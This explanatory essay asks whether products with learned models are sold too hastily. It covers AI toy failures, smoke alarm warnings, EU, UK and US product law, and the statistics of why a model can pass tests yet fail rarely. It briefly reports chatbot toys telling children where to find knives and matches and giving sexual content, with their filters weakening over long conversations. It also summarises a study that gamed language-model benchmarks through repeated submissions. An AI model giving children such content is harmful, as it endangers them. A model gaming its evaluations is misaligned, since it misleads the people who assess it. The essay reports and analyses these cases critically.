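In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission looked at the web pages of 184 connected products and found that nearly 89 percent did not state how long the maker would provide software updates. Security has often been weak too. The attacker who took over webcams and routers in 2016 got in largely by trying factory-set passwords. These findings suggest that makers neglect work that buyers cannot see, but neither is direct evidence about learned models.

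AI toys provide more direct evidence. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested four toys containing chatbots for its annual safety survey, *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, told testers where to find knives and matches and talked at length about sex. FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Come to Bear*. OpenAI suspended the toymaker for breaking its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports.

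Two months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after tests of three popular ones. In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), Jim Steyer, the organisation's founder, said the toys had not been tested with children "in a realistic way". Curio, which makes one of the three, replied that it designs its products around parental permission and control.

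PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs gave testers a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after its bunny failed the previous year's tests, but the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. The safety filters in both the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while in a mode that Ropet says prevents new photos.

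Shops then began to withdraw AI toys. NBC News found a plush cat that described massacres and gang rape, and Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw it after the broadcaster contacted them, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. On 23 November more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys. Nine days later the campaign group Fairplay announced that Amazon had removed most of them. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, according to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*.

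A few people found these failures by talking to a handful of toys, so the failures were not rare, and a maker could have run the same test in an afternoon. Such a test costs so little that almost any value of *s* should have justified it. Some makers must therefore have expected to lose almost nothing by failing, or have given the question no thought. Alilo cannot blame its second failure on ignorance, because PIRG had publicized the first. FoloToy's improvement also suggests that a small company could provide better filters.

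We can infer less from the toys about the rest of the market. PIRG and Common Sense Media campaign on children's safety, and the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026 are a small part of what is on sale. The dangers also came mostly from what the toys said, while the heater's model controls electrical power. The American toy industry's trade group, quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, points to mandatory safety standards and rigorous compliance testing. Those standards were developed for hazards such as choking and lead, so meeting them is little evidence of what a toy will say in a forty-minute conversation.

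Recent warnings about smoke alarms show that some sellers have little to fear from regulators. On 29 October 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told people to stop using a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm sold under the names JuzhiAnn, Yfwsrecinoe and JAEHSKA. It knew of seven cases in which the alarm had failed to sound in smoke or fire. About 51,825 had been on sale through Amazon and eBay since November 2023, for as little as $11. The Chinese retailer did not respond when CPSC asked for a recall. On the same day CPSC issued a similar warning about a GuardianSense/KLTseanife alarm after two reports of failure. Neither the manufacturer nor the seller of that alarm had responded.

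Neither warning suggests that the alarms contained a learned model, but both show the market in which makers sell such models. A company that can ignore the regulator and switch brand names has an *s* close to zero, so by the rule above, no realistic amount of harm will make it delay a product.

### Signs of caution

Some companies do stop selling a device when problems emerge. Nest halted sales of its Protect smoke alarm in 2014 over a fault it had found in its own laboratory tests. FoloToy's halt is weaker evidence of caution, because it came only after outsiders had published their results.

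Companies also postpone products. Apple announced in March 2025 that a more capable version of its Siri assistant would take longer than expected, and Tesla has repeatedly missed Musk's dates for letting customers' cars drive unsupervised. It is hard to know how much safety concerns contributed to these delays, because a company can't sell a feature that plainly doesn't work, however little it cares about rare accidents. Holding back a product that worked well in ordinary use would be stronger evidence of caution, but outsiders rarely hear about those decisions.

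The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument against the charge of haste. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test for every condition of use, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a major reason why organisations avoid them.

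Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, for example in American garment factories, mines and steamboats. They say this happens when companies can pass the cost of accidents to others and customers cannot judge safety. This kind of competition ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost. They recommend inspections, liability, labelling and certification, depending on the industry.

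Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a market that rewards caution is self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for careful deployment and leads the industry. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence to operate and closed. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. Four companies, these three and Tesla, are too few to establish that, and Waymo also had Alphabet's money.

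Their explanation of why cars differ from social media is more useful here. People can usually connect a car crash with the car, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about whether social media feeds cause the harms critics blame on them, so the companies face less pressure. Household devices fall between the two. A fire may destroy the heater that started it. If a frail person becomes dangerously cold overnight, relatives and doctors may blame the weather and never ask why the heating was off.

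The evidence of slow adoption also comes largely from hospitals, insurers and public agencies, which can question a supplier before they buy. Even that protection can fail, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when hospitals used it. A toymaker only has to convince a shop to stock a product, or until recently could simply list it online.

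The public record shows that some makers of cheap, lightly regulated products have sold learned models without doing tests that cost almost nothing. It contains much less evidence about established appliance and car companies, whose customers and regulators can find them. The cases of the toys and the alarms do not show that learned features made those companies less careful.

### Data that could settle the question

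The best comparison would match products that differ in little except the learned feature. Researchers could pair heaters of similar price, power and age from similar companies, one with an occupancy model and one with an ordinary thermostat, and compare how often each kind injures someone. They would need data on many heaters. Suppose heaters with ordinary thermostats injure ten people per million heaters a year and those with occupancy models injure 15. With a million of each kind over a year, the expected difference of five equals its standard error (√(10 + 15) = 5), so chance could easily explain it. With four million of each, the expected counts are 40 and 60, and the difference of 20 is twice its standard error.

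Recall rates would be easier to collect but could mislead. A high rate can be a sign of care, because a conscientious company recalls products that another company would leave on sale. The sellers of the silent smoke alarms never agreed to a recall, so a simple count would make them look safe. The maker of a connected product can also repair a dangerous model with an update that no recall database records.

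Injury reports also need to be compared with the number of devices sold. The CPSC gave a sales figure for only one of its two alarms. Seven reports among 51,825 alarms is about one in 7,400, but the true share of faulty alarms could be far higher, because most owners discover that an alarm is silent only if there is smoke.

Internal company records would show haste more directly. Investigators could check when engineers first learned of a hazard, what extra tests they requested and how often managers delayed a sale to run them. If companies that use machine learning in their products approved fewer of those requests than similar companies that don't, that would be strong evidence that automation encourages haste. Such records usually become public only through lawsuits and official investigations.

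### Compensation in Europe

Governments can raise *s* by making it easier for victims to claim. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier than the original wording implied. The old rules still apply to products that reached the market before then, such as a heater released in the first week of that December. The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

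An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that a company was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive treats developers of software, including AI, as manufacturers. A company that sells someone else's product under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or, if there isn't one, the company that stores and ships the product. Online marketplaces can be liable in some circumstances. When several companies are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, so a heater brand can't avoid liability by blaming the supplier of its model.

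The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A family cannot examine an occupancy model's weights, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim has shown that this is likely. Courts also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, any failure to prevent it.

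A company that sells a product early and never sends the promised correction can still be held liable. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive compensates people for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also stresses. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, so a toy's obscene story will rarely lead to a successful claim. Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence should be hard to use in the case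 of the sleeper under the duvet, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what heater companies usually test. It may be stronger for a failure so rare that no practical test would have revealed it.

Even generous compensation rules help only people who know what injured them. Suppose half of the people injured by a heater realise that it was responsible, half of those who realise make a claim, and 60 percent of the claims succeed in full. The company then pays for 15 percent of the harm (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the new rules on evidence made every claim succeed, it would pay for 25 percent, still well below the 40 percent at which it would delay the heater. Bad publicity, recalls and higher insurance premiums would add to the company's costs. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why the law needs ways to detect harm as well as ways to compensate people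 for it.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants AI companies treated like the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replies that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. For physical products, the new Product Liability Directive already largely does what van Sparrentak wants, so the dispute matters more for harm that the directive leaves out.

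### European rules before sale

Safety rules can require every competitor to do the same work before selling, which helps when companies that delay would lose customers to a rival. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 and covers most consumer products where the risk isn't covered by a more specific law. It requires makers to analyse a product's risks, consider any "evolving, learning and predictive" functions, and report serious accidents they learn about. Products also need a responsible company inside the EU, which should make it harder for a seller to ignore the authorities. The regulation does not specify how to test a learned model.

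The AI Act is more specific about models, but its main duties for products do not apply yet. After amendments in 2026, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from August 2028, and those for some other high-risk systems from December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The product rules were originally due a year earlier. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time. Campaigners who want AI toys withdrawn from sale until they are proven safe would also object to the delay, but because it demands too little.

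When the duties begin, makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout each system's life and use training data that represent the places where it will operate and the people there. They will also have to keep technical records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Under the act, technical standards and the maker's own assessment determine what level is appropriate.

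Many household models will never count as high-risk. Under the act as adopted in 2024, a model that serves as a safety component of a regulated product is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess that product. The act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people, so the heater's occupancy model could qualify as one even if its maker calls it a comfort feature. But European law generally lets makers assess a heater's electrical safety themselves, so the high-risk rules usually would not apply to the model.

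The Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of safety components that have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It covers robot lawnmowers and motorised beds but excludes most household appliances, including heaters. It is unclear whether the requirement applies to a model that a company trains in the laboratory and then freezes, because the model learned its behaviour from data but does not evolve once the product is in use.

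The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost anything with software and a network connection, though not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report attacks that exploit a weakness in their products, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to design products securely and supply security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. They will also have to tell buyers when this support ends, which would provide the information that the American survey found missing. But the law does not require anyone to fix an occupancy model that cannot detect a person under a duvet, because that is not a security flaw.

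### Britain and the United States

British law on connected products also focuses on security. Since April 2024, makers of most consumer devices have had to avoid universal default passwords, give people a way to report security problems and publish how long they will provide security updates, though they can choose a short period. Separate regulations from 2005 require consumer products to be safe, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets victims claim for defective products without proving that anyone was careless. That act predates app stores and household AI, and it offers less help than the new EU directive to victims who cannot inspect the software.

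In 2025, Parliament gave ministers wide powers to write new product rules, including rules for software. J. Paul Wright, who co-leads the British campaign group Alliance 4 Children, complains that the government has not yet used these powers on AI toys. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* that 52 MPs and peers want the toys taken off sale until their makers prove them safe.

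In the United States, most household products need no federal approval before sale. A company must tell the CPSC within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can order a recall after a formal hearing, but it usually negotiates one. If a seller doesn't respond, the commission may warn the public instead, as it did with the alarms. The smoke alarm standard it recommends, UL 217, includes the hamburger test, but a marketplace seller can avoid the test by never having its alarm certified. State courts decide most injury claims, so what a victim must prove varies by state.

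Two states have gone further on toys. California will ban the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban starts on 22 February and covers toys for children aged 12 and under. A ban removes the advantage of selling first, but it also treats every company in the category alike. Giella lists Miko among the brands that Amazon removed, although PIRG's researchers had noted improvements in its robot. A company has less reason to pay for better safeguards if shops and legislators exclude it because of its rivals' failures.

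None of these British, American or European laws sets a maximum rate of dangerous mistakes for a learned model in a household product. European makers usually follow a recognised technical standard to show that a product complies, and American courts often consider whether a product met industry standards. In practice, what counts as legally safe for the heater's model would depend heavily on the tests in those standards.

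## Why a model can pass every test and still fail rarely

Because the law leaves so much to technical standards, it matters what passing a test can establish. Suppose a standard requires a test in which the occupancy model decides 10,000 times whether to switch the heater on or off, and the model makes no dangerous mistakes. A million heaters that each make ten such decisions a day make 10 million in total, so the test covers only a thousandth of one day's use.

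### What a clean record allows

If a model fails with probability *p* on each decision, the chance of *n* independent decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death, provided *n* is above 30. For the heater, 3 in 10,000 means up to 3,000 dangerous errors a day.

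The 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a model that fails once in 10,000 decisions would cause about 1,000 errors a day and still have a 37 percent chance of making no errors in the test (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). If ten companies submitted models that bad, three or four would probably pass with no errors.

| Test decisions with no dangerous error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day this allows in a million heaters | Time needed with 1,000 test heaters |
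|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 | 100 days |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | about 8 years |

A million heaters in people's homes would make those 30 million decisions in three days, though that helps only if somebody notices the errors.

The rule also assumes that the decisions are independent. Ten thousand readings taken a minute apart could come from just 21 nights, with one person lying in much the same position for hours. If a mistake tends to last all night, the test is effectively a sample of 21 nights, and a model that made no mistakes in it could still fail on 13 percent of nights.

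### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to software whose failure could kill. They took a typical requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They assumed that the chance of failure is the same for every input, and noted that even more testing would be needed if that chance changed over time.

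Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because each remaining fault tends to cause failures less often than the last. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after one repair and on 0.08 percent after six. They extended this trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

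Butler and Finelli's results are more encouraging for slow products. A system that receives one input a day needs far fewer correct answers to get through a mission than a flight computer, which may process ten inputs a second. If each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that the slower system could meet the billion-to-one requirement after 1.3 years of testing. By the same formula, a heater making ten decisions a day would need about 13 years on one computer, or one year on 13. Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than collecting about 4 billion test cases that represent real homes and determining the right answer to each.

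A heater can tolerate a higher failure rate than an aircraft, so its maker needs fewer test cases. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at safety integrity level 4, the strictest level, while accepting that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, who were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

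Real self-driving cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, which increases the number of test miles needed. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that they are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and showing a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because they treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

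Injuries are common enough that detecting a 20 percent improvement in their rate would take only 161 million miles. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. A reduction that large is very unlikely to be luck. Deaths are much rarer, so even 270 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average in 2013.

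### Picking the luckiest version

These calculations apply to a single model that the engineers fixed before the test. During tuning, engineers may instead train 100 versions of the occupancy model, score them all on the same 1,000 cases and keep the best.

Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases, and every version has a true failure rate of 1 percent. The versions will fail on ten cases on average, with a standard deviation of about three (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1), and the best of them will typically fail on about three. If the company ships that version, it will believe the failure rate is 0.3 percent when customers will actually experience 1 percent.

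Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-measured of *K* candidates overstates its true gain when the test cases are fresh:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ.

σ is the spread of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance due to real differences between candidates, and κ is how far the best of *K* random draws from a bell curve usually lies above the average (about 2.5 for 100 draws). The heater's 100 versions are equally good, so *h*² is zero and the formula gives an overstatement of about eight failures. The exact figure is nearer seven because failure counts this small don't quite follow a bell curve. If half the variance came from real differences, the overstatement would be half as large for the same spread.

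The example assumes that the versions fail independently. In practice, versions trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases. If all 100 failed on the same ten cases, every version would show ten failures, and picking the best would not make it look more reliable than it is. Between these extremes, the bias from picking the best is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two versions' failure counts. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, so the best version would show six or seven failures instead of three.

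*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pairs of classifiers, drawn from a set of 66 image classifiers, were both right or both wrong on the same image. They matched on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected at their accuracy if their errors were unrelated. The paper showed that this similarity lets researchers try about four times as many models on one test set before the scores become unreliable.

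The same similarity makes a second model less useful for checking the first. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and errors coincided far more often than independence would predict. Two models that each err once in a million decisions would err together once in a trillion only if their errors were unrelated. Showing that two models rarely fail together takes as much testing as showing that one model rarely fails.

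### Years of using the same test

Engineers usually look at the test scores, change something and try again, so later versions depend on the test results of earlier ones. In theory, this can make the scores much less accurate. Mania and colleagues give the possible error as roughly √(log *k* / *n*) for *k* versions chosen in advance and tested on *n* cases, and as much as √(*k*/*n*) for versions that exploit earlier results. For 100 versions and 10,000 cases, these errors are about two and ten percentage points, respectively.

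Overfitting to tests has been milder in practice than in theory. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 data-science competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboard. One explanation is that developers mostly react when a new model clearly beats the previous best and ignore other results, so they learn little about the particular test cases.

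That protection weakens when a product has several scores. A heater's maker might compare versions on missed dangers, false alarms, memory, speed and energy use, and a version that loses overall can still be the best on one of these. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the number of test cases required grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. They also attacked four collections of language-model tests with a program that repeatedly submitted random mixtures of two models and used the published scores to assemble a final mixture. When the program received only total scores that set a new record, the final mixture came first on the reused cases but not on fresh ones in 49 percent of trials on average. This rose to 95 percent when the program received separate scores for each task.

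These deliberate attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, far more than a heater team would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. However, an automated search over model structures and settings could make thousands of comparisons without anyone intending to exploit the test.

### What fresh cases cannot repair

A simple way to correct for luck is to pick the winner on one set of cases, then score it once on cases that played no part in the choice. On 1,000 new cases, the heater's winning version would fail about ten times again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more thorough method for language-model systems. Engineers fix a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions, using one part to choose among them and the other to score the choice. In experiments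 with eleven models, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default settings.

But fresh cases from the same source leave out the same situations. Suppose sleepers under duvets make up one in 10,000 of the decisions that the test represents. A random set of 10,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and so does a second set. Suppose they then make up one in 200 decisions during a cold week. If the model always fails on them, a million heaters will make 50,000 dangerous errors a day. That is about 17 times the upper bound of 3,000, which was correct only for the tested distribution.

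In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured how much a small shift in test data can affect accuracy. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83 to 72 percent.

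Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop in accuracy: tuning to the old test, a difference between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain about one point of the drop. The newest models lost the least, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is evidence against tuning, which should have made the newest models lose the most, because their developers had had the longest to adapt to the old test. The remaining explanation is the images, and when the researchers kept only the easiest new ones, the models scored almost as well as they had originally. The researchers had carefully tried to avoid a shift in the images, but it lowered scores far more than nearly a decade of reusing the same test.

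Medicine has similar cases. The National Academies committee reports that models trained on images from certain MRI scanners lose accuracy on other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease perform poorly on data from different hospitals. Testing on new patients from the original hospital would not have exposed the problem.

Optimisation can even create the shift. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate on historical data and the analyst splits the data properly, yet the predicted benefit of the chosen decision is entirely illusory. The optimiser picks a decision that the data barely cover and whose benefit the model overestimates. A heater company could make this mistake with a comfort model fitted to rooms between 18 and 24 °C. The model might predict that letting bedrooms fall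 to 10 °C would save the most energy without making anyone uncomfortable. Holding back half the data wouldn't reveal the error, because neither half contains a room at 10 °C.

### Equal scores from different cues

Even without luck or reuse, a test may not distinguish between two models. For example, one occupancy model might detect people by their warm outline and another by their small movements. Volunteers in the laboratory are warm and make small movements, so both models would score the same. At home, the first would miss someone under a thick duvet, and the second would miss someone who sleeps very still.

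Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several models fit the training data and the test but behave differently elsewhere. Two models' accuracies can differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. If the two occupancy models disagree on one test case in 1,000, their scores are at most 0.1 percentage points apart. But if they disagree on 5 percent of cases in real bedrooms, one could be five percentage points less accurate there, and the test scores would not show which.

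Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google made the problem widely known in 2020. They trained models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The models scored almost the same on ordinary tests, but their results varied much more on deliberately distorted pictures and on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. Which model a company sells could therefore depend on chance during training.

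The ImageNet results are evidence on the other side, because models with similar scores on the old test usually had similar scores on the new one. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in many other data sets, with exceptions including images of tissue from different hospitals. So ordinary accuracy is often a good guide to performance after a shift, but a maker can't know in advance whether its product is an exception. An average over thousands of pictures also reveals little about how a model handles a single rare situation such as the duvet. To check that, the maker needs test cases in which warmth and movement point to different answers.

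### What shrinking can remove

After choosing a model, engineers still have to shrink it to fit the heater's chip. Suppose one test case in 1,000 shows a sleeper under a duvet, and the full-size model gets all of these right. If the shrunken model gets them all wrong but its other answers stay the same, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, which most teams would consider an excellent result.

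Sara Hooker and colleagues found this kind of uneven damage in image classifiers in 2019. Pruning the networks barely changed overall accuracy, but the errors fell disproportionately on a small group of unusual images. The later results on voice commands and language models are more mixed. Rare cases are at risk, but shrinking a model doesn't always damage them most.

If shrinking a model flips 5 percent of its answers between right and wrong and accuracy falls by one percentage point, then 3 percent of answers have become wrong and 2 percent have become right. This means 30 new errors per 1,000 cases, but the accuracy score reflects only the net increase of ten. Some of the 30 could be dangerous even if all 20 improvements are trivial.

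This problem is easier to check than most because the maker doesn't need to know the right answers. The maker can run both models on the same recordings from homes and look at every disagreement. The small model's failure rate can't exceed the large model's failure rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If they agree on a million independent recordings, the 3/*n* rule puts the disagreement rate below three in a million. This bound applies only to homes like those in the recordings, and the maker must repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the method of shrinking it.

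### Luck and cheating

A model can pass every test and still fail in use without anyone having been dishonest. Volkswagen, by contrast, is the best-known case of a company that designed a product to recognise its test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of equipping diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, which used ordinary written rules rather than a learned model.

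Testing on new cases guards against choosing a model that scored well by luck, but it would not have caught Volkswagen, whose software would have detected a new laboratory test much as it did the old one. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on roads. A regulator could likewise measure heaters in ordinary bedrooms, or change details of the test that should make no difference, such as the colour of the walls or the time of day. A product that does much worse after such a change is relying on something peculiar to the test.

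That result alone would not prove cheating. If a company trains its occupancy model on many recordings from the official test chamber, the model may depend on the chamber's bare walls and steady temperature without anyone intending it. Investigators would need design documents or messages to distinguish this from fraud, though the person in the cold bedroom is equally badly off either way. Standards bodies face a conflict because a precisely described test, like the one with the hamburger patties, lets any laboratory repeat the result, but a dishonest company can also learn from it exactly what to look for.

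### Testing the hard cases on purpose

Test engineers have a strong objection to the arithmetic about random trials, because no sensible tester picks cases at random. Suppose again that sleepers under duvets account for one decision in 10,000, and that the model gets a fifth of those decisions wrong. Random testing would take about 50,000 decisions, on average, to produce one such failure (1 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.2)), while a tester who asks volunteers to lie under duvets would need about five.

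Deliberate tests can support numerical claims as well as find faults. If situation *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of all decisions and the model fails on a fraction *f*ᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is

*p* = Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ.

After 300 independent duvet tests without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives a maximum *f* of 1 percent. Multiplied by one in 10,000, this means duvets cause at most one dangerous error per million decisions, or ten a day across all the heaters. Random testing would need 3 million decisions without a failure to support the same limit. This is why Kalra and Paddock, after showing that test driving is not enough, recommend simulation, accelerated testing and tests of chosen scenarios. Dietterich similarly recommends sampling according to risk, but warns that no single validation method is enough.

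The calculation holds only if the maker knows how common each situation is. If duvets account for one decision in 200 during a cold week, the same 300 tests allow 500 errors a day. The maker also needs test cases that behave like real ones. A simulator can produce a million sleepers overnight, but if it lets too much body heat through the duvet, the model will pass the simulated tests and still fail in real bedrooms. The final tests must also use new duvets, because once engineers have retrained the model until it passes with ten particular duvets, results on those ten no longer measure how well it handles others.

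The hardest condition is that the list of situations must be nearly complete. Let *q*₀ be the share of decisions that involve something nobody listed. The tests don't measure how the model handles these, so the maker must allow for it failing on all of them. If *q*₀ is one in 10,000, these failures alone could add up to 1,000 errors a day, however well the model does on everything else. Similarly, Dietterich calls engineered systems "robust yet fragile" because designers who optimise a product against known hazards can leave it vulnerable to new ones.

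The maker can also use random sampling to check the list, without waiting for the model to fail, by collecting random recordings from homes and seeing whether each one fits a listed situation. If 3 million independent recordings all fit, *q*₀ is probably below one in a million, in which case the unlisted situations add at most ten errors a day. But somebody has to check all those recordings and recognise any unfamiliar situation from an infrared image, possibly the same image the model got wrong.

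Some products allow a more complete list of test conditions than others. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that engineers can define the conditions in which a curtain air bag must inflate and recreate them in a laboratory, whereas a self-driving car can encounter almost any conditions. A heater falls between the two, because it stays in one room but its maker doesn't choose the room, the bedding or the people. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty about self-driving cars to remain even after the best available tests. They suggested pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability.

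## What happened when tested products met untested conditions

Researchers can find out what a test has missed by taking a product that did well on it and changing something the test holds fixed. They have done this with smoke alarms, by cooking different food, and with automatic brakes in cars, by changing the clothes on a dummy pedestrian.

### Ten kinds of cooking

*Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024), a study from the US standards institute NIST, examines whether the one dish in UL's hamburger test can represent cooking in general. The researchers built a mock kitchen with an electric stove and mounted a row of alarms on the ceiling. Four models met the current edition of the UL standard, so they had passed the hamburger test. Six were older models that never had to pass it. Two of the older models had ionization sensors, in which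 smoke disturbs a small electric current. Two had photoelectric sensors, which detect light scattered by smoke, and two had both.

The researchers cooked ten dishes until they were well done but not burnt. They made each dish six times with the extractor hood off and six times with it on, for 120 runs in all. They moved the alarms between repeats to even out the effect of position. They counted an alarm as sounding if it went off during cooking or in the two minutes afterwards.

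| Runs in which alarms sounded, hood off | New models | Older ionization | Older photoelectric | Older dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiling hamburgers | 46% | 75% | 17% | 50% |
| Frying a hamburger | 71% | 58% | 25% | 25% |
| Frying bacon | 83% | 92% | 75% | 67% |
| Dark toast | 50% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| Regular toast | 25% | 42% | 0% | 4% |
| Toaster pastries | 13% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Frozen potato fries | 13% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
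| Frozen pizza | 8% | 17% | 0% | 8% |
| Stir-fried vegetables | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grilled cheese sandwich | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten dishes | 31% | 43% | 12% | 21% |

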